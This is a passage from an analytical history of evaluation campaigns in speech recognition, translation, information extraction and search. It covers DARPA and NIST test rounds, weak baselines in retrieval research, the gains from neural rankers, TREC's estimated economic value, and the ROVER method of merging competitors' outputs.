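GALE's targets show what DARPA wanted, but not what its contractors achieved. Even a full series of yearly scores would need careful interpretation, because the test documents changed from year to year. Olive thought BLEU, the automatic metric, was a great research tool for scores between 20 and 50 on its 100-point scale, but found that it was not sensitive to accuracy or to whether a reader could understand the text. He printed two understandable but clumsy passages, each from a different system in NIST's 2005 test, and challenged his audience to tell which had a BLEU score of 51 and which had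 34.

Machine translation did improve greatly in the following decade. In March 2018 Microsoft reported that bilingual judges rated its Chinese-to-English translations of news sentences as highly as professional ones. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators as judges. When the judges saw whole articles instead of single sentences, they clearly preferred the human translations. Machine translation had become good enough that the old method of judging one sentence at a time no longer revealed the remaining errors.

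### Information extraction

For each event in a news report, a system in the MUC campaign filled in a form with details such as who attacked whom, where and with what weapon. The usual score, the F-measure, combines precision (P), the share of the system's entries that are right, with recall (R), the share of the correct entries that it found:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that finds half of the correct entries and gets 70 percent of its own entries right scores 58 on a scale of 100.

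The top score was slightly lower in 1998 than in 1992. The best systems scored about 56 in 1992 on texts about terrorist attacks in Latin America, about 53 in 1993 on English texts about business joint ventures, about 57 in 1995 on changes of company management, and about 51 in 1998 on rocket and missile launches.

The subject changed each time, so this does not prove that the systems had stopped improving. From 1995 the teams also had only about a month to adapt their systems to the new subject, much less than in earlier rounds. A system that scores 57 after a month of preparation may well be better than one that scored 56 after many months. But if the methods had been improving as quickly as in speech recognition, scores should have risen despite these changes.

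MUC also tested simpler tasks, and the systems did much better on those. In 1995 the best system scored about 97 at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, close to the level of human annotators. The best score fell to about 94 in 1998, partly because the test articles were about a different subject from the training articles. The best systems that year scored about 82 on recordings of news broadcasts transcribed by a speech recogniser. Filling in a whole form was harder because the system had to connect the names correctly, often across several sentences, and one wrong connection could make several entries wrong.

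### The early gains in search

Buckley and colleagues tested four yearly versions of Cornell's search engine, SMART, on the questions of 1994 and 1995. These are the average precision scores:

| Version of SMART | 1994 questions | 1995 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.207 | 0.154 |
| 1993 | 0.284 | 0.163 |
| 1994 | 0.342 | 0.201 |
| 1995 | 0.385 | 0.294 |

The score rose by 86 percent on the 1994 questions and 91 percent on the 1995 questions, or nearly 25 percent a year. This is strong evidence of improvement, because only the software changed within each column. But the pace depends on the choice of questions. On the 1994 questions, which were longer, the biggest improvement came in 1993 and the gains then shrank. On the short 1995 questions, the biggest improvement came with the 1995 version, which had a new way of weighting words that suited short questions. The 1995 questions are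 the safer measure of that version's gain, because its team could have studied the answers to the 1994 questions but not the 1995 ones.

The pace of improvement slowed, as the Cornell team had expected. In *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, Voorhees and Harman report a larger comparison, in which the Cornell laboratory ran seven versions of its SMART system, from 1992 to 1998, on all seven sets of questions. Effectiveness roughly doubled over that period. A search that would have put three good documents in the top ten in 1992 would typically put six there by 1998. Voorhees and Harman argue that other systems performed about as well as SMART, so its improvement was typical of the field.

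By 1998 performance had levelled off for SMART and the other systems. This was partly because many researchers had moved on to TREC's newer tasks, such as searching across languages, and partly because the remaining ideas helped with some questions and hurt with others, so the average did not change. In the summer of 2003, researchers from 12 organisations spent six weeks investigating this with seven search systems. They analysed the failures on 45 questions by hand, spending 11 to 40 hours of work on each question. The systems returned different documents but tended to fail on a question for the same reason, usually because they all missed the same aspect of it. For well over half of these questions, existing techniques should have given much better results, but nobody knew how to make a system choose the right technique for each one.

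### Ten years of improvements that did not add up

Researchers nevertheless kept publishing improvements. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether these had accumulated. They collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC's collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of these papers claimed to have improved search, often by a statistically significant margin, but the scores in 2008 were no higher than a decade earlier.

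The explanation was that most papers compared their new method with a weak baseline, the older system it was supposed to beat. Many baselines scored below the median system in the original TREC round, so a new method could easily beat its baseline and still be worse than what several teams had achieved years before. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues from the same year, counts 108 relevant papers. On the standard search tasks, only three reported scores above the best automatic entry in the original round, even though later researchers could study the answers and the original teams could not. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, beat all but four of the later results on the 1998 collection.

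Reviewers also had trouble noticing the problem because they could not easily compare scores across papers. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, which researchers had made by selecting or combining parts of 11 original ones. The one clear exception to the plateau was a newer task from 2003, finding the best web pages on a broad topic, where published scores continued to rise.

The same group checked TREC's own entries in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009). They ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, and used the results as a common standard for comparing the original entries. Neither the median nor the best entries had improved overall. This finding is more serious than the one about published papers, because teams at TREC could not choose a weak system to be compared with. It is compatible with SMART's early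 gains if most of the field's improvement came in the first two or three years. On the 1994 questions, three quarters of SMART's gain between 1992 and 1995 had come by 1994.

### Later checks on the plateau

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) object that the Melbourne group's charts mixed long and short questions. A system given only a few keywords has less information than one given a full description, so comparing their scores is unfair. For short questions alone, they found that later papers had reported scores above the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and that most of the papers had done so on two collections. They conclude that the evidence for a plateau is weaker than many researchers assumed.

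They agreed, however, about weak baselines, and their experiments show why these matter. They applied six techniques for making search results more varied to 71 entries from TREC's web track. A significant improvement on a weak system was a poor predictor of an improvement on a strong one, and sometimes the technique made the strong system worse. A technique may not help if the system already uses the same information. For instance, adding related words to a query may contribute nothing if the search engine already does so.

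The next check used Robust04, a collection of about half a million documents and 250 questions from TREC's 2004 round. By 2018, many researchers were using neural networks to rank documents and reporting better results. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin ran the same test as two recent papers, using an older method that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query. With careful tuning, the older method matched the best neural system in the first paper (both scored 0.297) and beat the best in the second (0.299 to 0.272). Lin suspected that researchers put less effort into tuning the baselines they compare against than into tuning their own methods, since a better baseline makes the improvement look smaller.

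Two papers prove little about a whole field, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, surveyed the literature from 2005 on. They found 109 papers with usable scores on Robust04, and the scores showed no upward trend. Only six papers beat the best entry of 2004, which had scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.369, came from a 2009 method that merged several rankings. A third of the papers used a baseline below the median entry of 2004, a practice Armstrong and colleagues had warned against ten years before the 2019 study. When the team added five neural models to a strong baseline, only one improved it significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315.

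### Did neural networks break the plateau?

Results improved very soon after these criticisms. In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model that was trained on large amounts of ordinary text and that other researchers could adapt to their own tasks. Earlier neural rankers had mostly learned about relevance from much less text. BERT could identify a passage that answered a question even when the two shared few words.

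*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes BERT's effect on scores on MS MARCO, a test that Microsoft built from real questions to its search engine. A system scores 1 on a question if it ranks the correct passage first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to tenth place, and these scores are averaged over all the questions. On 2 January 2019 the best system scored 0.281. Five days later, a system using BERT scored 0.359, an improvement of 28 percent. Microsoft kept the answers to the test questions hidden, so the team could not have tuned its system to them directly.

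NIST's blind round later that year confirmed the result. In TREC's new track for neural search, BERT-based systems from many teams did much better as a group than earlier neural systems. That is more convincing than one high leaderboard score, because a single team might have been lucky. Google and Microsoft also said in 2019 that they had improved their public search engines with models of this type. Lin took back his earlier scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which he wrote only a year after the first article.

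*Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020) also broke the old record on Robust04, using a larger language model called T5. An ordinary keyword search first selected 1,000 documents. The model then estimated the probability that each ten-sentence section of a document was relevant, and the program ranked the documents by their best section. This raised the score from 0.290 to 0.384. The team trained the model to judge relevance on MS MARCO and used none of the answers from Robust04, so the gain is less likely to come from tuning to an old public test.

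That is a 15 percent improvement over the best entry of 2004, 16 years earlier, and far slower progress than SMART made in its early years. Some of the improvement may also come from the questions. T5 received a full sentence describing what the user wanted, while many earlier systems had only a few keywords, a mismatch Kharazmi and colleagues had complained about. The new models also needed many training examples. When Nogueira and colleagues trained a small version of BERT on only 2,000 examples from MS MARCO, it scored 0.127, worse than the 0.184 of plain keyword search. Lin's original doubt that neural networks could improve search without large amounts of training data was therefore partly right about the models of 2018.

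The table shows the main series of scores. Higher is better for every metric except word error rate.

| Task and metric | Period | First score | Last score | Did the test stay comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read news sentences, word error rate | 1993–1994 | 11.7% | 7.2% | No: new sentences and looser rules on training |
| News broadcasts, word error rate | 1995–1998 | 27% | 13.5% | No: one programme at first, then many |
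| Telephone calls in EARS, word error rate | 2002–2004 | 25–30% on earlier tests | About half the 2002 rate | Yes, for the halving: NIST reused a hidden test |
| Switchboard calls from the 2000 test, word error rate | 2000–2017 | About 19% | 5.1% | Yes, but the answers were public |
| Arabic and Chinese text in GALE, accuracy | From about 2006 | 55% | Five-year target of 95% | The second figure is a target, not a score |
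| Filling in forms about events (MUC), F-measure | 1992–1998 | About 56 | About 51 | No: new subject each time |
| SMART on the 1995 questions, average precision | 1992–1995 | 0.154 | 0.294 | Yes: Cornell reran the old versions |
| Search on Robust04, average precision | 2004–2020 | 0.333 | 0.384 | Mostly: same documents, but public answers and different question lengths |
| Search on MS MARCO, reciprocal rank | January 2019 | 0.281 | 0.359 | Yes: same hidden answers |

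## Did the campaigns cause the improvement?

The campaigns probably made speech recognition and search improve sooner by giving researchers data they could not otherwise afford and showing which methods worked. They did not produce most of the methods, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the progress was due to them, since that depends on what would have happened without them.

### The rival explanations

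A lot else was changing while the scores rose. Computers became faster every year, so researchers could train larger models on more speech. IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition since the 1970s, and AT&T had taken it up before DARPA's first test. DARPA paid for much of the research as well as the tests, and that funding might have led to progress without any scoring.

It is also unclear which part of a campaign mattered. If the improvement came mostly from shared data, a government could have achieved much of it by publishing the recordings without holding rounds. Much less data could have been enough if the main cause was competition.

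A clean test would compare two similar fields with the same data and funding, holding evaluation rounds in only one of them. No agency has run such a test, but some comparisons help. Cornell's reruns of its old search engines show that most of its gain came from better methods. Faster computers can explain that gain only by having made more elaborate methods practical.

A leading laboratory did not need a DARPA contract either. LIMSI in France had the lowest error rate in the main 1993 speech test, and Cambridge University did very well the next year, both as foreign volunteers. But they trained their systems on the campaign's data and took its tests, so their success is evidence that the data and the test rounds were valuable.

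A campaign evidently cannot guarantee progress when nobody has a good enough method. The Message Understanding Conferences had shared data, blind tests, workshops and government money, but the best score on their hardest task was no higher in 1998 than in 1992. Progress on TREC's standard search task also stalled while its rounds continued.

Blind testing may not be essential. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Such benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". But open test data can also give a false impression of progress. In search, ten years of published gains on TREC's public collections produced no overall improvement.

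### What the first speech tests settled

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make the boldest claim for the campaigns. They argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after outside funders began to set its goals and score its results, and that this change largely caused the progress. They base this history on 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers.

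Before the tests, DARPA gave a few leading AI laboratories two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, a manager could learn something from a speaker's nervousness or from the faces of the other grant holders. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed comparing systems by their accuracy on blind test data.

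By this account, Carnegie Mellon's system in the 1987 test relied on rules written by experts. BBN's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a series of hidden states and learns from recordings which sounds each state tends to produce. BBN's system did slightly better. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

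The tests settled an argument about hidden Markov models, but they were not the source of the idea, which researchers had known about since the 1960s. The method would probably have prevailed without the tests, because IBM and AT&T were already using it and computers were becoming fast enough to train it properly. But the universities might have taken longer to accept it if the evidence had been a company's description of its own results.

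Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the main conferences in their field had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Some of the credit for this shift belongs to IBM, whose researchers were already publishing on statistical translation in 1988, before DARPA tested any translation systems.

Koch and Peterson compare the field before and after 1987, but computing and data were changing then too, which weakens their argument. Some of their witnesses had also run the tests or built the winning system, and were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. Their evidence is better on how the tests changed researchers' minds than on how much the tests sped up the systems' improvement.

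Funding alone had certainly produced disappointing results for DARPA. In the 1980s it committed about $1 billion to Strategic Computing, a programme that covered faster chips, supercomputers, expert systems and self-driving vehicles. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a book about the programme, describes the results as mixed, perhaps because many of the programme's goals were premature. This is weak evidence about language technology, since most of those goals were quite different and depended on hardware that did not yet exist.

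### Where researchers went

The campaigns also affected what people worked on. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, traced this through about 13,000 papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A program sorted the papers into 100 topics by vocabulary, and two senior researchers named the topics and discarded 27 meaningless ones. For each year from 1980 to 2008, the team counted how many people had published on both topics in each pair of the remaining topics.

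Two years count as similar if the same pairs of topics, such as speech recognition and parsing, had many authors in common in both years. Grouping similar years gave four periods: 1980–88, 1989–94, 1995–2001 and 2002–08. The second coincides with the government's MUC and air travel evaluations. The grouping did not use the dates of the evaluations, which makes the match more convincing.

Anderson and colleagues found that the evaluations brought new people into the field and that their topics linked the older research to modern statistical methods. The share of authors who kept publishing also rose steeply in that period, and again after 2002. They conclude that the field became more closely integrated both times.

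This supports the idea that the campaigns built a research community. It cannot separate the effect of scoring from the effect of DARPA's contracts, because researchers had good reason to move to a topic that DARPA was paying for. Publication records also do not show whether the people who moved built better systems than they would have built elsewhere.

### What was TREC worth?

Only one study has formally estimated the economic value of a campaign. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimates TREC's economic effects from 1991 to 2009. NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, in 2008 to carry out the study.

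They first considered asking researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them, but dropped the idea because people found it hard to estimate what they would have spent without it. Instead they used contingent valuation, a survey method that economists apply to things without a market price, such as clean air. They asked respondents how much value TREC had contributed to their organisation's research.

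The survey worked like an auction. It calculated a sum for each respondent and asked whether TREC had been worth at least that much:

Sum = (M + N × V × P) × X

M is the annual fee for joining a data consortium, N is the number of search researchers the respondent could answer for, V is the yearly cost of employing one researcher (about $146,000), and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P started at 50 percent. It rose to 70 percent and then higher, up to 1,000 percent, if the respondent said "yes", and fell to 25 percent and eventually to zero if the respondent said "no".

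For example, given the $20,000 company fee in the questionnaire, a company with ten researchers that had used TREC for ten years would first be asked whether TREC had contributed at least $7.5 million. That number may influence someone with no clear figure in mind. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point can affect the answers, and say that a method without this problem would have needed a larger sample.

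They received 404 responses and used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. They made one estimate from the benefits these people reported, and a larger one by assuming that other American organisations had gained as much per dollar of research spending.

| | Benefits respondents reported | Estimate for all US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1991–2009 | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
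| Benefits after discounting | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs after discounting | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefits divided by costs | 3.35 | 5.07 |

TREC cost about $29 million to run in 2009 dollars, and participants spent about $1 million more to attend the workshops. (One sentence in the study gives the running costs as $41.7 million, but its yearly figures add up to $29 million.) Discounting reduces later sums by 7 percent a year, so a dollar of benefit in 2009 counts as about 30 cents in 1991. The first ratio is $53,267,846 / $15,916,193 = 3.35. If we believe the respondents, each discounted dollar spent on TREC brought American researchers $3.35 in benefits.

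The survey's sample may have skewed its results. The team recruited through TREC's own mailing list and that of the main professional society for search research. The survey turned away anyone who had never used any of TREC's resources, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used its test collections. Rowe and colleagues concede that many people probably took part because they had benefited, which makes the sample "somewhat biased".

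The survey's wording may also have raised the figures. Before asking about value, the survey listed ways research might have suffered without TREC, such as weaker data and time wasted on unpromising methods. It also told respondents that their answers would help TREC plan its future. Respondents therefore had an interest in a high figure, and NIST, which had commissioned the study, arguably did too.

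The total also depends on very few people, because companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million in reported benefits and only 28 respondents worked for companies. In follow-up interviews, people from companies typically said they had thought about what it would have cost to build equally good products on the same schedule without TREC. A company facing that cost might have accepted a worse or later product instead, which would have made its true loss smaller.

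Rowe and colleagues left out the time that teams spent preparing their entries, on the grounds that the teams would have spent it on research anyway. They also assumed that without TREC, nobody would have started anything like it in 18 years, although they think another agency might eventually have done so. This assumption matters little for the ratio of benefits to costs. If another agency had stepped in at the end of 1999, only the earlier years would count. Respondents reported about $35 million in benefits for those years, against about $11 million in costs, a ratio of 3.2 before discounting.

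TREC very probably paid for itself. Even if respondents had overstated its value threefold, the benefits would still have exceeded the counted costs. But this mostly shows that TREC made research cheaper. A company that did not have to build its own test collection saved money whether or not TREC improved its search engine.

### How much did TREC improve web search?

The survey asked separately about improvements in search engines. On average, respondents thought people could find information on the web about twice as fast in 2009 as in 1999, and that TREC had enabled 32 percent of this improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculate that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over those years. They call both survey estimates "highly subjective" and leave them out of the benefit-cost ratios.

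The 32 percent figure is an average of guesses by people who mostly used TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, believed that TREC had revived research on search, but he told the team that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer kept up with the amounts of data that search companies were using. His account casts doubt on the figure because most of the decade in question came after that.

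The search engines of 2009 could still have been using earlier TREC research. In the mid-1990s Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Varian, then also at Berkeley, for the names of search experts. This led him to a paper that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC, and Brewer based the Inktomi search engine on its formula. This is a rare case where we can trace an idea from a campaign to a product. But Cooper might have published the formula elsewhere without TREC, and Brewer found it through colleagues.

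Link, Rowe and Wood, who co-wrote the study, later tried a statistical approach. In *Information about Information* (2011), they report that research organisations that used TREC's information had better search performance than those that did not. We would expect this if TREC helped them, but also if the best groups were simply keener to use TREC.

### Does yearly scoring punish new ideas?

The campaigns may also have delayed some of the progress. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995), the speech researcher Hervé Bourlard observes that researchers normally pursue whatever lowers the error rate, and argues that this often suppresses innovation.

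By the mid-1990s, laboratories had been tuning the leading method for years. Bourlard compares a system tuned this way to a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution exists further away. A new method has not had this tuning, so it will almost certainly do worse at first. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the argument in a journal article under the same title.

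Yearly rounds make this problem worse if a poor score threatens a team's funding. Suppose a new method needs five years of work before it beats the old one. A team that adopts it will lose four times in a row, in front of its competitors and its funder. A team that improves its old system by a few percent each year will look like the better investment until the new method overtakes it.

Defenders of the campaigns have two answers. One is Kenneth Church's point that without scoring, adventurous researchers would have had no grants rather than more freedom. This is a good defence of starting to score in the 1980s, but a less convincing reason to score every team every year once funding had returned.

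The other answer is that a shared test allows a group with unfashionable ideas to prove its point without first persuading the leaders of the field. Church and Liberman write that the recent emphasis on evaluation and shared benchmarks has been good for deep neural networks. Colleagues had told them privately that the field was slow to appreciate these networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea.

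Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages. A shared test helps a new method once it starts to outscore established ones. Bourlard worries about the earlier years, when the method still scores worse and someone has to keep funding it.

An organiser can reduce the harm. The optional tests of 1993 did so by letting a new technique show promise without beating the best laboratory. DARPA's EARS programme also later paid a team under Nelson Morgan, one of Bourlard's co-authors, to work on unconventional methods.

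### The case of neural speech recognition

Neural networks are a good test of the objection, because Bourlard and Morgan used them for speech recognition long before they became the standard method. In their approach, a network estimates which speech sound each short stretch of a recording is likely to contain, and a hidden Markov model combines these estimates into words. Most leading systems of the 1990s used simpler statistical formulas to estimate the sounds.

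Some researchers still pursued this approach within DARPA's rounds. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, describes a neural system for transcribing news broadcasts, which they presented at a DARPA workshop. They combined it with conventional models and studied how network size interacted with the amount of training data. The campaign had given them the recordings and an audience of competitors.

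Neural networks nevertheless remained a minority interest. Koch and Peterson attribute this mainly to practical problems: training was slow on ordinary processors and often took several attempts, with no guarantee of a good result. Other methods were easier to use and about as accurate. Neural networks became less popular across machine learning at around the same time, including in areas without yearly government evaluations, so DARPA's scoring can only have been part of the reason.

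The breakthrough came between 2009 and 2011. Researchers at the University of Toronto first showed that networks with many layers could beat older methods at recognising speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recordings of sentences read aloud that DARPA funded in the 1980s. In 2011 a team at Microsoft trained such a network on the Switchboard telephone calls, and it made about a third fewer errors than a conventional system with the same training data.

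Neural speech recognition therefore benefited greatly from the campaigns' data. The researchers did not have to record and transcribe hundreds of hours of conversation, and they could compare their systems with earlier ones on a well-known test. Without Switchboard, Microsoft could have used private recordings, but other laboratories would have had more trouble checking the result.

The methods and the hardware came from elsewhere. According to Koch and Peterson, Andrew Ng and his students had shown by 2007 that graphics chips, made for video games, could train neural networks much faster. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and others had improved the training methods. Church and Liberman note that Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on networks when they were out of fashion. Bourlard thought the pursuit of lower error rates discouraged that kind of persistence.

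DARPA ended the EARS rounds on telephone speech years before Microsoft's result, but the data remained useful. This suggests that a campaign's recordings and transcripts can matter more in the long run than its rankings. Still, the rounds were the reason DARPA collected so much data, checked it carefully and agreed on how to score it.

### Did scoring narrow AI research?

Neural networks later displaced most of their rivals, and Koch and Peterson think benchmarking helped. They counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, the number on deep learning rose sharply while the numbers on other methods stagnated, a result they call a "monoculture".

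Their explanation is that researchers whose careers depend on record scores will make small changes to the best existing method, because that is the safest way to set a record. These researchers will also neglect whatever the score leaves out. Early papers in machine learning often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Later papers mostly printed a table of accuracy scores.

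However, scoring alone does not explain when the narrowing happened. DARPA began its speech tests in 1987, and for the next 25 years researchers worked on a wide range of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. The narrowing started only after large datasets and graphics chips had given one method a clear advantage. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and argue that limited computing power, peer review and mathematical theory had kept the field diverse until then.

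A related paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and large neural networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which was the networks' strength. Because the networks were so hard to understand, reviewers had difficulty judging them by anything except their scores, which made benchmarks even more important.

It is harder to say whether the narrowing did harm, because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved. Concentrating on a method that works is also a sensible way to make progress, and deep learning later brought large gains in speech recognition, translation and search. Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask what a field loses when it concentrates its evaluation too much, but they do not regard benchmarking as a mistake.

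Governments no longer have much control over AI research or its evaluation. Koch and Peterson estimate that the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion combined. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Companies have also taken over much of the scoring, and Baack (2026) argues that the benchmarks they highlight when they release a model serve their market position more than scientific comparison.

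## What did combining competitors' systems add?

After an evaluation round, the organiser holds every competitor's output on the same test. In 1997 NIST showed that it could merge these outputs into one that was better than any of them, a technique called system combination. The merged output often had around a tenth fewer errors than the best single speech recogniser, and merging improved translations too. It helps much less with large language models, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

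### How ROVER merges transcripts

In NIST's 1997 test on telephone conversations, BBN's recogniser had the lowest word error rate, 44.9 percent. Carnegie Mellon's had 45.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Jonathan Fiscus of NIST compared the two systems' errors in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*. At least one system had made an error in 5,919 stretches of the test. Only BBN's was wrong in 738 of these and only Carnegie Mellon's in 755, so one system could have corrected the other in almost 1,500 stretches.

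Fiscus wrote a program called ROVER, short for Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction, to find such corrections automatically. It takes one system's transcript as a base and aligns a second transcript with it, using the same method as NIST's scoring software. It then aligns a third transcript with the result, and so on. This produces a row of slots, each containing the systems' words for that position. If a system has no word there, the program enters a blank, which can win the vote. Adding the transcripts in a different order can change the slots, so the alignment is not always the best possible.

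The program then holds a vote in each slot, without looking at the neighbouring words. NIST had asked each team to supply a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every word, and ROVER can use these as well as the number of votes:

score(w) = a × (share of systems proposing w) + (1 − a) × (confidence in w)

A word's confidence is either the average or the highest confidence among the systems that proposed it. The setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how much the votes count.

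Suppose one system proposes "ship" with a confidence of 0.9, and two propose "chip" with an average confidence of 0.45. If a, the weight given to the share of votes, is 0.5, "ship" scores 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.62 and "chip" scores 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.56, so "ship" wins. If a is 0.7, "chip" wins by 0.60 to 0.50.

Fiscus chose *a* by trying many values on part of the 1996 test data and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors. He then merged the 1997 entries of five laboratories, whose error rates ran from 44.9 to 50.2 percent. The merged transcript had an error rate of 39.7 percent when ROVER only counted votes, and 39.4 percent when it also used the highest confidence. That is about 12 percent fewer errors than BBN's system. Simple voting was significantly better than every individual system on all four of NIST's statistical tests.

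The confidence scores made little difference with five systems, but they had been important in the 1996 data, where there were only three. The best single system had an error rate of 44.5 percent, which simple voting reduced to 43.5 percent and voting with the highest confidence reduced to 40.4 percent. With three systems, a tie means that all three gave different outputs, which happened 5,320 times in about 30,000 words. Without confidence scores, ROVER had to break these ties arbitrarily.

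### Why voting works, and when it fails

Imagine three systems that each choose wrongly between two words 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them are wrong at once:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three systems each get 20 percent of words wrong and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to 10.4 percent. With five such systems, it would be 5.8 percent. But if all three systems make their errors on the same words, the error rate stays at 20 percent.

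The mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Most real cases lie between independence and complete overlap. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on mathematics competitions, uses a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

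N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

The 1997 recognisers' errors were far from independent. In three quarters of the stretches that contained an error, both BBN's and Carnegie Mellon's systems had made one. This is why ROVER removed an eighth of the errors rather than half of them. Systems that get a word wrong may still output different wrong words, so the right word can win with two votes out of five, which is impossible in a two-way choice. ROVER fails when only one system is right and the others all output the same wrong word.

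### Merging translations

Speech recognisers all output words in the order they were spoken, so their transcripts are fairly easy to line up. Translations are harder to line up because two good ones can put the same phrase at opposite ends of a sentence. RWTH Aachen University in Germany developed a version of ROVER that handles these differences in word order, and several European projects used it.

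The program takes one translation as a skeleton and finds the matching words in the others. It then rearranges the others to follow the skeleton's word order, which gives a network of slots like ROVER's. The skeleton largely determines the word order of the result, so the program repeats this with each translation as the skeleton and joins all the networks. Finally, it looks for the best path through the combined network. A word gets votes from the systems that proposed it, with some systems weighted more than others, and the program also favours short word sequences that occur in the original translations. The researchers set the weights on development data.

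*EU-BRIDGE MT* (Freitag, Peitz and colleagues) gives an example from a talk translated from German. The reference translation was "continue to show up for your piece of it, whatever that might be". The University of Edinburgh's system produced "continue to be there for your contribution, which may be his time". Karlsruhe's produced "except for your contribution, whatever it may be". The merged version was "continue to be there for your contribution, whatever it may be", which none of the systems had produced. Turning this into the reference would take seven edits, compared with nine or ten for each of the originals.

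### The gains in Europe and in GALE

The table compares the best single system with the merged output. Speech results are word error rates, where lower is better, and translation results are BLEU scores, where higher is better.

| Project and test | Who supplied the systems | Best single system | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-STAR, English parliamentary speeches, 2005 | Seven partners | 10.6% | 9.9% |
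| TC-STAR, Spanish parliamentary speeches, 2005 | Four partners | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| Quaero, German broadcasts, 2010, ignoring capitals | Three teams | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Quaero, German-to-English news from 2010 | Four groups with five systems | 24.1 BLEU | 26.0 BLEU |
| EU-BRIDGE, English-to-French talks | Four partners with five systems | 33.2 BLEU | 34.0 BLEU |

The TC-STAR figures come from Mostefa, Hamon and Choukri (2006), *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Language Translation within TC-STAR*. In English, the vote beat the best single system even though the merged systems included one with an error rate of 50 percent and another with 24.6 percent. TC-STAR then gave the merged transcripts to all the translation teams, so differences in their scores could not be due to one team having a better speech recogniser.

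Quaero also used merged transcripts as the input for its translation tests, but the benefit is less clear. *Speech Recognition for Machine Translation in Quaero* (Lamel, Courcinous and colleagues, 2011) reports that merging lowered the German error rate only when capitalization was counted, from 21.2 to 18.1 percent. Capitals matter in German because every noun has one. The merged French transcript had an error rate of 19.6 percent, ignoring capitals. The paper gives 20.8 percent for the best French system in the merger, but elsewhere lists one partner's French system at 19.0 percent on the same data, so merging may not have helped with French at all.

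The German result was probably weak partly because the partners had already merged systems of their own, which left fewer errors for other laboratories' systems to correct. Aachen, for example, merged several versions of its German recogniser, reducing the error rate on development data from 19.8 percent for the best single version to 17.3 percent.

The translation results also need careful reading, because researchers can fit the weights for combining systems too closely to one set of texts. The EU-BRIDGE partners measured their published gains of up to 1.4 BLEU points on texts they had also used to set the weights. On English-to-French talks they had not used for this, the gain was 0.8 points. When they set the weights on those talks instead, the gain there rose to 2.1 points but fell to 0.3 on the other set.

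In GALE, DARPA's translation programme, laboratories worked together more closely. *Development of the SRI/Nightingale Arabic ASR system* (Vergyri, Mandal and colleagues) describes the Arabic recogniser that one team used in the 2007 evaluation. Its developers came from SRI, Aachen, the University of Washington and Nelson Morgan's institute in Berkeley, several of which had competed in earlier campaigns. Merging systems generally helps more when they come from different laboratories, because their outputs tend to differ more. But it is hard to tell how much merging contributes to a jointly built system's performance, because the partners also share data and ideas.

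### Why rivals agreed to share

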